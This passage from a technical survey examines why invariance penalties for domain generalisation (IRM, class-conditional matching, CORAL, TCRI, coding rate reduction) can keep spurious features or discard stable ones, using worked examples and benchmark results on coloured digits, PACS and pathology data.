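| Plain training, unseen environment | 28.3% | 49.5% |
| IRM, unseen environment | 15.2% | 57.4% |
| Average agreement of colour and label in the sources | 85% | 70% |

The last row, calculated from the mismatch rates, gives a simpler explanation for the improvement under plain training. Shape agrees with the label 75% of the time, which makes colour the better predictor in the first pair of sources and the worse one in the second. Plain training pools the images and ignores their source, so two identical sources at 0.3 would give it the same data distribution as sources at 0.1 and 0.5. The improvement therefore comes from the weaker average correlation between colour and label, and the difference between the sources adds nothing further.

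Methods that use the environment labels can benefit directly from the difference between environments. With sources at 0.1 and 0.5, the distributions of colour given the label are a total variation distance of 0.4 apart, so relying on colour incurs a much larger penalty than with the original pair, where the distance is 0.1, or with two sources at 0.3, where it is zero.

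## Can the constraint discard the right features, and do other constraints do better?

The counterexamples so far concern features that pass the invariance test in training but fail in new environments. The constraint can also reject a feature that works in every environment. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) describes such a case in general terms, and a small calculation shows the effect. Let $X$ be a binary cause of the label $Y$, where $Y$ equals $X$ except that a random quarter of the labels are flipped. This rule is the same in every environment, and only the frequency of $X=1$ changes.

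| | Source 1 | Source 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of X = 1 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Probability of Y = 1 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Probability of X = 1 given Y = 1 | 0.75 | 0.96 |
| Probability of X = 1 given Y = 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Probability of Y = 1 given X = 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Error of "answer X" | 25% | 25% |
| Error of "answer 1" | 50% | 30% |

The distributions of $X$ given the label differ across training environments by 0.21 in class 1 and by 0.5 in class 0, so $\kappa=0.5$. The only other deterministic features of a binary input are constants. Adding noise to $X$ shrinks the gap to $0.5\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the Dobrushin coefficient, but the gap reaches zero only when the feature does not depend on $X$. Exact invariance therefore leaves only a constant. In a new environment where $X=1$ has probability 0.1, always answering 1 is wrong 70% of the time, while answering $X$ is still wrong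 25% of the time.

Balancing the labels doesn't stop the constraint from discarding the feature, because $\kappa$ is computed within each class. Balancing also makes the probability of $Y=1$ given $X=1$ differ between the sources. It was 0.75 in both, and after balancing it stays at 0.75 in source 1 but falls to 0.56 in source 2.

The plain risk stays constant here, but the balanced error of "answer X" is 25% in source 1 and 39% in source 2, because it misclassifies three quarters of class 0 in source 2. A developer who needs the same error rate on each class in every environment would have reason to distrust this feature, though a constant prediction does worse, with a balanced error of 50%.

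Arjovsky and colleagues extend the argument to any discrete input that determines the label up to random flips. They argue that, for almost every pair of input distributions, class-conditional matching rejects every informative representation. The argument depends on the flips. Lowering the flip rate from 25% to 1% reduces $\kappa$ for $X$ from 0.5 to 0.07, and without flips $\kappa$ is zero because the feature then equals the label.

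### More environments, less information

Each new source adds conditions that the features must meet. Nguyen and colleagues express this with mutual information $I(Z;Y)$, the amount by which knowing the features reduces uncertainty about the label. Their ideal objective maximises

$$I(Z;Y)-\lambda\sum_{i<j}I(Z;D\mid Y,\,D\in\{i,j\}),$$

where $D$ is the environment. Each term in the sum is zero exactly when environments $i$ and $j$ have the same class-wise feature distributions. Their theorem supposes that the best representation for every set of sources is exactly invariant. If one set of sources contains another, the best representation for the larger set then carries no more label information than the best one for the smaller set.

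A larger set of sources adds penalties that are never negative, so the best attainable value cannot rise. This proof assumes that adding sources does not change $I(Z;Y)$, which requires measuring it on one fixed distribution. If it is measured on the pooled sources, it can rise. For example, if 10% of the images from the first sources show tumours, a perfect feature carries 0.47 bits about the diagnosis. Adding equally many images from hospitals where 90% show tumours raises this to 1 bit.

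The theorem also doesn't imply that information must fall, since a feature that is invariant in all environments survives however many sources are added. A fall can also help the developer. In the linear example with two spurious features, the information lost by adding the third source came from those features, and test accuracy rose from 4% to 84%. Nguyen and colleagues expect a moderate number of diverse sources to suppress spurious correlations in this way, and attribute the harm to excessive heterogeneity. Measuring mutual information with the source labels does not distinguish a useful loss from a harmful one.

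Their test of the penalty weight, outlined earlier, shows both effects. It uses one split of PACS, a collection of images of seven kinds of object in four styles (photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches). The probe that predicts the source would be right about 33% of the time by chance.

| Penalty weight | Discrepancy between sources | Accuracy of the probe | Accuracy on the unseen style |
|---|---|---|---|
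| 0 | 0.055 | 93.4% | 89.2% |
| 0.001 | 0.026 | 92.5% | 89.2% |
| 0.01 | 0.025 | 89.5% | 91.7% |
| 0.1 | 0.022 | 80.1% | 89.2% |
| 1 | 0.021 | 75.5% | 84.1% |
| 10 | 0.001 | 34.6% | 16.1% |

An accuracy of 16.1% is close to guessing among seven classes, so the heaviest penalty has produced something like the constant in the first example. The smallest penalty halves the discrepancy without changing test accuracy. Between weights of 0.001 and 1, the discrepancy barely changes, while accuracy rises by 2.5 points and then falls by 7.6. Measured invariance predicts test accuracy poorly here, even on a single split.

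A second experiment varies the number of sources in the coloured-digit problem with rotated images. Each source has its own rotation and its own rate of mismatch between colour and label. In the test environment, colour is unrelated to the label, so a classifier has to use shape, which agrees with the label 75% of the time. The comparison method is CORAL with different penalty weights.

| Number of sources | CORAL, weight 1 | CORAL, weight 500 | Subset method |
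|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50.8% | 50.8% | 50.8% |
| 5 | 50.8% | 50.8% | 57.1% |
| 7 | 68.5% | 60.0% | 74.0% |
| 9 | 72.0% | 64.9% | 75.3% |
| 11 | 70.4% | 67.7% | 74.8% |
| 17 | 69.4% | 59.8% | 73.5% |

Accuracy rises and then falls, and it falls further under the heavier penalty. The theorem doesn't explain this fall. A feature that recognises the digit at any rotation stays invariant however many sources there are, so the constraint never forces accuracy much below 75%. Because the total number of training images was fixed, each of 17 sources had less than a fifth of the images that each of three would have had. Noisier estimates of the features' means and covariances could therefore account for part of the fall. CORAL usually matches these statistics without regard to class, so the experiment provides little evidence about class-conditional matching.

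### Sharing features within subsets of environments

As a remedy, Nguyen and colleagues propose requiring invariance only within groups of environments. Their network has six small expert subnetworks and a router that assigns each image a weight for every expert. For each expert, the penalty compares a class's features between two sources, and it gives the comparison more weight when the router sends that class to that expert in both sources. With the published settings, the comparison has weight 0.96 if the expert receives all the images concerned and still has weight 0.25 if it receives none.

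On PACS, selective alignment reached 90.9%, up from 89.1% for the same architecture without alignment, while aligning all pairs lowered the score to 87.1%. A control that aligned randomly chosen pairs scored 87.0%, but its selection was almost identical to aligning all pairs, so it is a weak test of whether the choice of pairs matters.

The theoretical case for subsets rests on an example with four environments and two binary features, each coded as −1 or +1. In two environments $X_1$ equals the label and $X_2$ is noise, and in the other two the roles are reversed. The sum $X_1+X_2$ is exactly invariant and uses both features, although Nguyen and colleagues argue that a globally invariant representation must lose one of them. Given $Y=1$, the sum is 2 or 0 with equal probability in all four environments, and given $Y=-1$, it is −2 or 0 with equal probability. A classifier that predicts the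 sign of the sum, and guesses when the sum is 0, is correct on 75% of inputs.

No predictor that sees only $X_1$ and $X_2$ does better on average over the four environments. When the features disagree, both labels are equally likely, and the input does not show which group the environment belongs to. The router has the same limitation because it receives the image but no environment label. Subset invariance can help only when the image shows which group it comes from, for example because it is a sketch rather than a photograph.

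### Keeping the label's probability fixed

In the first example, the probability of the label given $X$ is the same in both sources, so label-conditional invariance accepts the feature that class-conditional matching rejects. Arjovsky and colleagues designed IRM to find features that meet this condition. They note that class-conditional matching could solve the usual coloured-digit problem equally well, because the distribution of digit shapes and the distribution of labels both stay the same there. If the mix of digits changed, the matching would fail.

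Class-conditional matching does better in the example of hospitals A and B, because it accepts the abnormal-nuclei feature that label-conditional invariance rejects. Even a constant feature fails label-conditional invariance, since the probability of a tumour given a constant is the tumour frequency, which is 50% in A and 10% in B.

The practical version of IRM has a separate weakness. To avoid solving an optimisation problem inside another, it multiplies the network's score $f$ by a dummy weight $w$ and penalises

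$$\Big\|\nabla_w R_{S_i}(w f)\big|_{w=1}\Big\|^2,$$

which is zero if rescaling the score cannot improve it to first order. With labels −1 and +1 and squared loss, this happens when $\mathbb E[fy]=\mathbb E[f^2]$ in each source.

The two-bit example of Kamath and colleagues, where adding environments did not help, shows why this is too weak. Shape disagrees with the label 10% of the time, and colour disagrees at a rate $b$ that varies. Let the score have the sign that shape indicates, with size $u$ when colour agrees with shape and $v$ when it doesn't. The condition becomes

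$$u(0.9-b)+v(b-0.1)=u^2(0.9-0.8b)+v^2(0.1+0.8b).$$

Both sides are linear in $b$, so a score that satisfies the equation at two colour rates satisfies it at every rate. The intended solution, $u=v=0.8$, ignores colour, but $u=0.956$, $v=0.294$ also satisfies the equation and depends on colour. Half the mean squared error of this second score is 0.15 at a source rate of 0.2 and 0.17 at 0.25. Both are lower than the shape-only score's 0.18, so minimizing the training loss selects the colour-dependent score. Its loss in the reversed environment is 0.38, as reported earlier.

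This score's confidence is wrong, but its sign still follows shape, so its yes-or-no answers are wrong only 10% of the time in every environment. The full label-conditional constraint would reject the score, but only narrowly, because when shape and colour agree, the expected label is 0.946 in one source and 0.929 in the other. If shape disagrees with the label more than about 14.6% of the time, as it does in the standard coloured digits (25%), the equation has no solution of this kind that uses colour.

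Neither the full nor the practical constraint helps when a spurious feature is equally reliable in all sources. If colour matches the label 90% of the time in each of two sources, the probability of the label given colour is the same in both, so colour satisfies both constraints.

### Matching images of the same object

Mahajan and colleagues respond to their own counterexample by comparing individual inputs instead of distributions. Their penalty is the distance between the features of two inputs that show the same object in different environments, such as two scans of one tissue slide made at different hospitals.

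In the compensating-stain example, the flawed feature $x_1$ differs by exactly 1 between two scans of the same tissue, while the stable feature $x_1-x_2$ is identical. Object matching therefore favors $x_1-x_2$ over $x_1$, the reverse of class-conditional matching. It also accepts $X$ in the first example of this section, because changing how often $X=1$ occurs doesn't affect pairs that share the same $X$.

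This constraint needs pairs of inputs that show the same object. Developers can create them by rotating an image or rescanning a slide, but most collections from different sources contain no shared objects. Pairing random inputs of the same class instead gives an average squared distance in the stain example of 0.67 for $x_1$ and 1.67 for $x_1-x_2$, which again favours the flawed feature, $x_1$. Mahajan and colleagues try to learn the pairs, which involves guessing which differences between inputs are irrelevant. They start from random pairs within each class and use a contrastive loss, which pulls the features of presumed matches together and pushes other features apart.

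Even correctly matched pairs can fail to reveal a spurious correlation that both environments share. Suppose the two hospitals each send 90% of tumour samples to a newer scanner that adds a tint. If they choose the scanner independently, 18% of tumour pairs differ in tint, so the penalty for using tint is positive. If they always make the same choice for a given sample, no pair differs in tint and the penalty is zero.

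### Separating two sets of features

Target-conditioned representation independence (TCRI) learns two sets of features, one meant to be stable and the other meant to capture whatever else predicts the label in particular environments. It penalises dependence between the two sets given the label and the environment, and uses only the stable set to make predictions on new inputs.

This constraint never compares feature distributions across environments, so a change in the frequency of $X$ does no harm. It also checks that the stable set is complete. Suppose two independent fair bits $A$ and $B$ cause the label, which is 1 if either bit is 1. Given $Y=1$, each bit is 1 with probability 2/3. If the bits were independent given the label, both would be 1 with probability 4/9, but the true probability is 1/3. If training puts $A$ in the stable set and $B$ in the other, this dependence raises the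 penalty, which pushes training to put both causes in the same set.

But independence is symmetric, so it can't determine which of the two feature sets is stable. In the coloured digits, shape and colour are independent given the label, and this still holds if training treats colour as the stable set and shape as the unstable one. Something else has to identify the stable set, such as a requirement that one classifier fit that set in every source. If colour is equally reliable in all sources, it also meets this requirement, and training then selects it because it gives lower source error.

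Conditional entropy minimisation addresses features that are invariant only in the sources. It adds a penalty on $H(Z\mid Y)$, the uncertainty about the features given the label. Suppose a stable feature equals the label, and colour matches the label 90% of the time in every source. Using both features or the stable feature alone gives zero error and $\kappa=0$. The pair has a conditional entropy of 0.47 bits and the stable feature has none, so the penalty removes colour.

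This works because the stable feature is less noisy than the spurious one. If shape agrees with the label only 75% of the time, its conditional entropy is 0.81 bits against 0.47 for colour, and the penalty reinforces the wrong choice, colour. A flexible representation can also make the penalty small while still using the spurious input. In the example of Ahuja and colleagues, a classifier with weights 1 and ½ makes no source errors but depends on the spurious input. If its yes-or-no answer serves as the feature, the conditional entropy is zero, but the balanced error in the new environment is still 50%. Dividing continuous features by 10 also lowers their entropy without removing any information.

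### Choosing the constraint by causal structure

The two opposite failures above suggest choosing feature-conditional invariance when the label causes the features, and label-conditional invariance when the features cause the label. For images, the causal direction is disputable, as with the pathologist's labels. The dialogue at the end of the IRM paper includes both cases. Annotators label most images by looking at them, but an X-ray's label may come from a biopsy.

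Behnam and Wang's method for choosing among the three invariances adds a soft minimum of their violations to the prediction loss. In the $X$-causes-$Y$ example, the penalty permits $X$ because the label-conditional violation is zero. In the hospital example, it permits the nuclei feature because the feature-conditional violation is low.

The drawback of this flexibility is that a feature needs to pass only one of the three tests. In the coloured digits with mismatch rates of 0.1 and 0.2, colour fails the feature-conditional and label-conditional tests. But it passes the marginal test, because with balanced classes each colour makes up half of the images in both sources. The soft minimum is therefore nearly as low for colour as for shape, and colour predicts the source labels better.

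The experiments on coloured digits fit this reading. The method reached 45.2% accuracy in the reversed environment, compared with 27.2% for plain training, 21.3% for IRM and 10.3% for a method that enforces feature-conditional invariance. Always giving the same answer would score about 50%. Arjovsky and colleagues report 66.9% for IRM with the same colour rates, so its score depends heavily on the training set-up.

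Identifying the structure worked better. With 5,000 synthetic samples, the method chose the correct structure in at least 95% of runs, and on data simulated from published causal networks it did so in 75% to 95%. On PACS, it chose label-conditional invariance when photographs or cartoons were held out, and feature-conditional invariance when paintings or sketches were. The causal relation between objects and their labels probably does not depend on which style is held out. A significance test also rejected all three invariances for every choice of held-out style, so Behnam and Wang describe the selected structure as the closest one, not as identified.

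On top of a fixed pretrained network, Behnam and Wang's method averaged 64.3% accuracy on PACS, compared with 62.2% for plain training, and it gained 4.4 and 3.1 points on two other object datasets. However, they chose the penalty weight by accuracy on the test environment, which a developer cannot do when that environment is unseen. When they trained the whole network, their method scored 95.0% and plain training 95.1% on the split that held out photographs.

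### Well-separated classes

Another family of methods constrains the geometry of the features. Maximal coding rate reduction rewards features that spread out overall but stay compact within each class:

$$J=\tfrac12\log\det(I+aM)-\tfrac12\sum_y\pi_y\log\det(I+aM_y).$$

Here $M_y$ is the matrix of average products of feature coordinates in class $y$, $M$ is its average over classes, and $a$ sets the coding precision. *On the Limits of Maximal Coding Rate Reduction for Out-of-Distribution Generalisation* (Zhou, Bi and colleagues, 2026) tests what this objective guarantees in a model with a stable bit that equals the label and an environmental bit that differs from the label at rate $\delta$. Each encoder maps the two values of its bit to perpendicular unit vectors.

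If $\delta=0.01$ in training and 0.99 at test time, the error of the classifier that uses the environmental bit rises from 1% to 99%. The value of $J$ is the same in both environments because the reversal only swaps $M_0$ and $M_1$. With $a=8$, the environmental encoder scores 0.477 and the best possible encoder scores 0.511. The gap between these scores vanishes as $\delta$ approaches zero.

They then add an invariance requirement, modelled on IRM, that a single linear transformation of the features maximise $J$ in every source. The environmental encoder meets this requirement exactly, even when $\delta$ differs between sources. With rates of 0.1 and 0.2, feature-conditional matching would at least give a nonzero $\kappa$ of 0.1, so requiring shared coding geometry is the weaker test.

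The result concerns encoders that are nearly optimal. When $\delta$ is above zero in every source, Zhou and colleagues prove that every exact optimum leads to zero test error in this model, but they don't establish whether training finds the near-optimal encoders that fail. They trained one network on the waterbird images with this objective. Its accuracy was 46.8% on test images whose background contradicts the usual pairing, and 10.9% on waterbirds over land. They give no figure for plain training under the same conditions, so the result doesn't show that the coding objective lowered accuracy.

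### What must hold in the unseen environment

Each of these constraints still needs an assumption about the test environment $T$.

| Constraint | What must also be true of $T$ |
|---|---|
| Feature-conditional invariance | The learned features keep their distribution within each class |
| Invariance within subsets | The router sends new images to experts whose features still predict the label |
| Label-conditional invariance | The learned features keep their relation to the label |
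| Object matching | Features that agree across matched source images also ignore the changes in $T$, and still predict the label |
| TCRI | The set chosen as stable keeps its relation to the label |
| Conditional entropy minimisation | The features that survive the penalty are stable in $T$ |
| Choice by causal structure | $T$ has the same structure, and the chosen invariance extends to it |
| Shared coding geometry | Class-wise feature distributions change little, a condition the coding objective doesn't enforce |

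The condition in the last row, which Zhou and colleagues propose, is a small test mismatch.

None of the penalties can replace these assumptions, because all of them are computed from source data. If a representation is changed only on inputs that no source contains, every penalty in the table stays the same, including object matching, whose pairs come from the sources. Restricting the representation can rule out such changes. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that in a linear model, with enough sources that are sufficiently varied, a predictor that is invariant across the sources is invariant across all environments of the model. The theorem covers $T$ only if $T$ belongs to that model, with the same linear relation between the stable variables and the label. They could not prove a corresponding result for non-linear representations.

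## What happens when neural networks are trained with these penalties?

A single test score doesn't show why a trained network fails in a new environment. The penalty may have left a gap between the sources, or closed it among the sources alone. It may also have closed it by removing information about the label. Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2022), in *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms*, separate these causes by taking the features from a network's last hidden layer and computing four error rates:

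1. the network's error in the training environments;
2. the lowest error that any linear classifier on these features can reach in the test environments;
3. the test error of one linear classifier fitted to training and test environments together;
4. the network's ordinary test error.

The first rate measures underfitting. A rise at the second step means the features no longer separate the classes in the test environment. A rise at the third step means the classes are separable there, but not by a rule that also fits the source environments. Any further rise at the fourth step comes from the classifier, since a better one existed for the same features. For the flawed feature in the compensating-stain example, the four rates are 0%, 0%, 25% and 37.5%, which matches the earlier split of the error between feature and threshold.

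Galstyan and colleagues measure invariance by how much better than chance a linear classifier predicts the environment from the features. They do this first among the training environments, then among the training and test environments together, and then within each class. Because the diagnosis needs labelled test data, it can only explain a failure after it happens.

### Small gaps between the sources

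The alternating-bands data of Mahajan and colleagues show how much a small gap can matter. Noise replaces the simple feature in 0% of inputs in source 1, 10% in source 2 and 100% in the test environment, while the banded "slab" feature stays the same. The table gives average accuracies over ten runs, and its last column is calculated from the two source accuracies.

| Training method | Source 1 | Source 2 | Test | Test accuracy implied by the sources |
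|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 100.0% | 96.0% | 57.6% | 60.0% |
| Conditional adversarial penalty | 99.9% | 96.0% | 55.9% | 60.9% |
| Conditional kernel-mean matching | 99.9% | 96.0% | 58.9% | 60.9% |
| Conditional covariance matching | 99.9% | 96.0% | 64.7% | 60.9% |
| Matching on the slab feature | 99.9% | 97.8% | 77.8% | 78.9% |

A classifier that used only the simple feature would score 100%, 95% and 50%. The first four methods score close to this. Mahajan and colleagues conjecture that the network learns the simple feature first and then keeps it.

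As calculated earlier, this feature violates the constraint only slightly, but the test environment magnifies the violation. Within each class, source 2 is a mixture of 90% clean inputs, like those of source 1, and 10% noisy inputs, like those of the test environment. Therefore

$$T(x\mid y)=10\,S_2(x\mid y)-9\,S_1(x\mid y),$$

and for any representation

$$T(z\mid y)-S_1(z\mid y)=10\,\big[S_2(z\mid y)-S_1(z\mid y)\big].$$

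The test mismatch, measured from source 1, is exactly ten times the source matching gap $\kappa$. If $\kappa$ were 0, the mismatch would vanish and the 99.9% accuracy would carry over to the test environment. But balanced errors in two sources differ by at most $\kappa$, so accuracies of 99.9% and 96.0% imply a gap of at least 0.039 if the classes are equally frequent, and therefore a mismatch of at least 0.39 in the test environment. Accuracy differences scale by the same factor of ten, which gives the values in the last column. These agree with the measured results to within 5 points, about what one would expect from the spread between runs.

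The network would adopt the stable feature only if the training loss outweighed the simpler feature's early advantage, but relying on the simpler feature lowers accuracy by only 5 points in one source. Matching on the slab feature works better because it treats inputs with the same slab value as the same object, but this requires knowing the stable feature in advance.

Coloured digits have the same structure. With colour mismatch rates of 0.1 and 0.2 in the sources and 0.9 at test, $T=8S_2-7S_1$ within each class, so the reversed environment multiplies any remaining gap by eight. Shui and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on 5,000 such digits, leaving out each of the three environments in turn. They also trained pretrained ResNet-18 networks on PACS and on Office-Home, a collection of 65 kinds of object in four styles. Each method ran with and without their smoothness penalty,

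$$\lambda_1\,\mathbb E_{\tilde x}\Big\|\frac{\partial\phi(\tilde x)}{\partial\tilde x}\Big\|_F,\qquad \tilde x=\sum_i\gamma_i x_i,$$

where $x_i$ is an input from source $i$ and the random weights $\gamma_i$ add up to 1. The norm of this matrix of derivatives, the Jacobian, limits how fast the features change near $\tilde x$.

| Test accuracy | Plain | Plain, smoothed | Conditional | Conditional, smoothed |
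|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, mismatch rate 0.1 | 60.2% | 65.0% | 62.7% | 70.3% |
| Digits, mismatch rate 0.2 | 65.7% | 69.4% | 66.7% | 72.2% |
| Digits, mismatch rate 0.9 | 26.8% | 29.1% | 27.1% | 30.6% |
| Digits, average | 50.9% | 54.5% | 52.2% | 57.7% |
| PACS, average | 77.7% | 79.7% | 80.3% | 83.3% |
| Office-Home, average | 54.7% | 55.9% | 56.3% | 59.1% |

(The published PACS table has about 93% under "Sketch" and 71% under "Photo" for plain training. *CoDoL* (2025) lists 79.1% for sketches and 97.8% for photographs with a larger network, so the two column labels are probably swapped. The averages don't depend on them.)

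Smoothing raised every average, including those of plain training, so part of its benefit is unrelated to matching. The gains were larger with the conditional penalty (5.5, 3.0 and 2.8 points on the three collections) than with plain training (3.6, 2.0 and 1.2 points). Too heavy a smoothness penalty lowered accuracy on PACS.

In the reversed environment, however, the best conditional result is 30.6%, so these networks still follow colour. A constant answer would score about 50%, and using the digit's shape could give 75%. If the unsmoothed conditional network was at least 75% accurate in the source with rate 0.1, its score of 27.1% implies $\kappa\ge0.06$. The other two digit tests are much easier because their sources include the reversed environment, so colour predicts the label poorly in the pooled training data even without a penalty.

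Another experiment by Shui and colleagues shows how measurements on the training sample can miss such a gap. They trained on rates of 0.2 and 0.9 and report more than 95% accuracy in both sources. But a random quarter of the labels is flipped, and no classifier can average more than 75% on fresh images from these two sources. The networks must have memorised labels in the training set. A penalty computed on memorised images can likewise be close to zero when $\kappa$, which is defined over the whole distribution, is not. Smoothing still improved accuracy in the unseen environments by 3 to 5 points.

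### Invariance that ends at the sources

Galstyan and colleagues built a coloured-digits dataset in which no weighting of the source environments can reproduce an unseen one. Each of the five environments has its own randomly drawn "colour" for each digit, a vector of 50 numbers, so an unseen environment contains colours that were absent from training. They used three environments for training, one for validation and one for testing.

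All the methods tested, including plain training, reached invariance among the training environments, as far as a linear classifier could detect. This is unsurprising because the training error was near zero, as explained earlier. But the unseen environments remained easy to distinguish from the training ones, and the error on the validation environment usually exceeded 80%.

The decomposition rules out lost information as the cause, because a linear classifier fitted to the validation environment's own features made almost no errors. The network had placed the new digits in separable groups, but in positions where the source classifier mislabeled them. Across models, error on the validation environment tended to be higher when the training and unseen environments were easier to distinguish, with a correlation of 0.4 to 0.5.

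One exception to this pattern was a penalty on the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, a kernel measure of dependence, which Galstyan and colleagues describe as making features independent of the environment given the label. At a penalty weight of about 1, the features became invariant across all seen and unseen environments, and the test error fell to 9%, equal to the training error. At a weight of 0.1, the test error never fell below 70%, and at much higher weights the features collapsed and even the training error rose. A penalty computed on the training environments can therefore produce invariance that extends to a new one, but this depends on the weight, and the training environments alone may not be enough to choose it. It also depends on the network. Wider versions of a ResNet-18 fitted the training data better under this penalty but were less invariant between training and unseen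 environments.

### Invariance that costs information

Camelyon-17, a collection of 450,000 small images of lymph node tissue from five hospitals, showed the opposite pattern. The task is to detect tumour tissue, and the class frequencies are the same in every hospital. The features were about as invariant between training and validation hospitals as among the training hospitals. But for the networks that performed well, the largest part of the error on unseen hospitals came from inseparability, meaning that even a linear classifier fitted to the unseen hospital's own labels made many of these errors. Invariance between training and unseen hospitals did not correlate with test error.

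The timing suggests that matching and loss of information go together. Early in training, the hospitals were easy to distinguish and separability was fairly stable. Separability started to vary widely only after the first few epochs, when the features became more invariant. The same thing happened in training without the penalties, so the penalties can't be the only cause.

To avoid this drift, Galstyan and colleagues froze the features of a ResNet-50 pretrained on ordinary photographs and trained only a linear classifier. The hospitals were still easy to tell apart from these features, but the error on the test hospital was 7.7%, or 7.0% without weight decay. A DenseNet-121 trained from random initial weights had an error of 28.7%. Invariance across training environments is therefore not necessary for good results on this collection. The two networks also differ in architecture and pretraining,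 so the comparison doesn't show that invariance caused the higher error. Galstyan and colleagues call the causal link unclear.

In *AdaptMIL*, Vardi, Schonberger and colleagues (2026) found a more specific way the same outcome can arise. A tissue slide is too large for a network to process at once, so the network encodes thousands of small patches and an attention module weights each patch's contribution to the diagnosis. They trained this module on lung cancer slides from one hospital and matched its output on those slides to its output on unlabelled slides from another, which makes this domain adaptation. The table shows balanced accuracy on the second hospital's slides for three pretrained pathology networks.

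| Pretrained network | Plain training | Class-wise matching, trained jointly | Class-wise matching, in two stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNI | 79.8% | 73.1% | 83.8% |
| CONCH-1.5 | 86.0% | 76.3% | 88.2% |
| H0-mini | 84.3% | 64.1% | 86.9% |

Training the attention module jointly with the matching penalty lowered accuracy by 7 to 20 points. With matching, the 50 most heavily weighted patches received 2.8 times as large a share of the attention as under plain training, so the network could make features from different hospitals more similar by changing which tissue it weighted most. In one run with a kernel penalty, the classification and matching losses both fell while accuracy on the target got worse. The two-stage version first matches features across hospitals with all patches weighted equally, then freezes those features and trains the attention module on source labels alone.

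Marginal covariance matching also lost between 4 and 19 points in the same joint set-up, so the damage isn't specific to class-wise matching. In adaptation, the class-wise penalty has to use predicted labels for the target slides, and wrong predictions can make it match one class to another.

Removing information about the hospital from a model's features doesn't always reduce its accuracy. In *Hospital-Specific Bias in Patch-Based Pathology Models* (2025), a classifier could identify the hospital from UNI's features with 78% accuracy. An adversarial module lowered that figure substantially but neither improved nor reduced the accuracy of disease classification, which stayed at about 93%.

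### Benchmarks with pretrained networks

The studies by Shui, Galstyan and Mahajan and their colleagues date from 2021 and 2022, and today's networks start from much larger pretraining. *Common Principal Component Networks for Domain Generalization* (2026) is the closest recent comparison for the conditional adversarial penalty. In it, Chen and Seghouane reran 13 existing methods under one training protocol, using a ResNet-50 and leaving out one environment at a time. They tested on PACS, Office-Home, VLCS (which combines four older photograph collections) and TerraIncognita (wildlife photographs from different camera locations). Yeom and colleagues list results for the same penalty and kind of network.

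| Collection | Plain, Chen and Seghouane | Conditional, Chen and Seghouane | Plain, Yeom and colleagues | Conditional, Yeom and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 84.1% | 83.6% | 85.5% | 82.6% |
| VLCS | 74.5% | 76.2% | 77.5% | 77.5% |
| Office-Home | 67.1% | 66.7% | 66.5% | 65.8% |
| TerraIncognita | 49.0% | 48.9% | 46.1% | 45.8% |
| Average | 68.7% | 68.9% | 68.9% | 67.9% |

The conditional penalty beats plain training by 0.2 points in one set of results, entirely because of the VLCS dataset, and trails it by 1.0 point in the other. It does worse when class frequencies are unequal, averaging 75.6% on five collections with many rare classes, compared with 77.6% for plain training. Yeom and colleagues take the baseline results for these collections from a 2022 study.

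Other forms of class-wise matching did better. Adding Yeom and colleagues' own alignment loss to plain training raised average accuracy, as reported earlier, and also raised accuracy on the worst VLCS environment from 64.3% to 66.9%. With DeiT-S, a small vision transformer, Nguyen and colleagues report average accuracy of 66.2% for matching within subsets of environments, against 61.9% for plain training. That gain is large for this field, but their method also adds expert subnetworks. An earlier expert network without their alignment scored 64.2%, so the matching probably accounts for two points or less.

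Vardi, Schonberger and colleagues (2026), in *Discrepancy Minimization Improves Cross-Hospital Robustness in Digital Pathology*, fine-tuned two pretrained pathology networks, UNI and CONCH-v1.5, to distinguish two kinds of lung cancer, using a penalty to match each class's kernel means across four labelled hospitals. They repeated this for all 15 choices of four hospitals out of six and tested each network on the two held-out hospitals. Balanced accuracy rose from 81.6% to 83.8% for UNI and from 80.5% to 82.5% for CONCH-v1.5. However, the baseline was a linear classifier on the original features, and the published comparisons include no network fine-tuned without the penalty, so fine-tuning alone could account for some of the gain. When UNI's features stayed frozen and only an added layer was trained to match features across hospitals, accuracy reached 82.5%.

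On general image collections, the choice of pretraining now affects accuracy far more than the penalty does. For a ResNet-50 pretrained on labelled photographs, *CoDoL* lists 85.7% on PACS with plain training and between 84.7% and 86.0% with marginal matching. A ResNet-50 from CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and captions, reached 90.3%. Larger models leave almost no room for improvement. In *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025), a plain linear classifier scored 98.6% on features from CLIP's ViT-L/14 and 96.1% on features from DINOv2, a network pretrained on images without labels.

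Accuracy on harder collections still leaves room for improvement. *Harmonizing and Merging Source Models for CLIP-based Domain Generalization* (2025) reports that a CLIP network averages 74.3% over five collections with plain fine-tuning and 74.6% with kernel matching. However, that kernel matching aligns marginal feature distributions, not class-conditional ones, and Chen and Seghouane ran their newer networks only with their own two methods. The evidence for class-wise matching on current pretrained models therefore comes mainly from the pathology study and Nguyen and colleagues' transformer, and neither completely isolates the effect of the penalty.

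High scores on these collections are also hard to interpret. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) points out that data leakage often compromises such tests, because a model like CLIP may have been pretrained on the supposedly unseen style. A network pretrained on millions of sketches isn't extrapolating when it classifies the sketches in PACS. The same paper warns that forcing full invariance on a pretrained model could make it forget useful features.

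### Choosing a model without test data

The results above depend heavily on the penalty's weight. A developer can choose the weight by measuring accuracy on held-out images from the sources, on each source in turn after leaving it out of training, or on a separate validation environment. In experiments, researchers can also choose it by accuracy on the test environment itself, but developers can't do this when the model is deployed.

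The rule for selecting a model can change a result more than the choice of method. The conditional adversarial penalty scores 82.6% on PACS and 77.5% on VLCS when models are selected on source data. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) lists 85.8% and 79.9% for the same penalty when models are selected on the test environment. On PACS, the penalty is 1.0 point behind marginal adversarial matching with selection on source data, but 0.6 points ahead with selection on the test environment.

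Source accuracy is a weak guide to test accuracy in the slab experiment too. The three conditional penalties have the same source accuracies, 99.9% and 96.0%, but their average test accuracies range from 55.9% to 64.7%. Leaving out a source wouldn't help, because the experiment has only two and the remaining one would have nothing to match.

A separate validation environment helps if it resembles the test environment in the relevant respects. On their coloured digits, Galstyan and colleagues found correlations between validation and test accuracy of 0.98 for the kernel dependence penalty, 0.80 for covariance matching and 0.31 for marginal adversarial matching. On Camelyon-17, they found essentially no correlation between accuracy at the validation hospital and accuracy at the test hospital.

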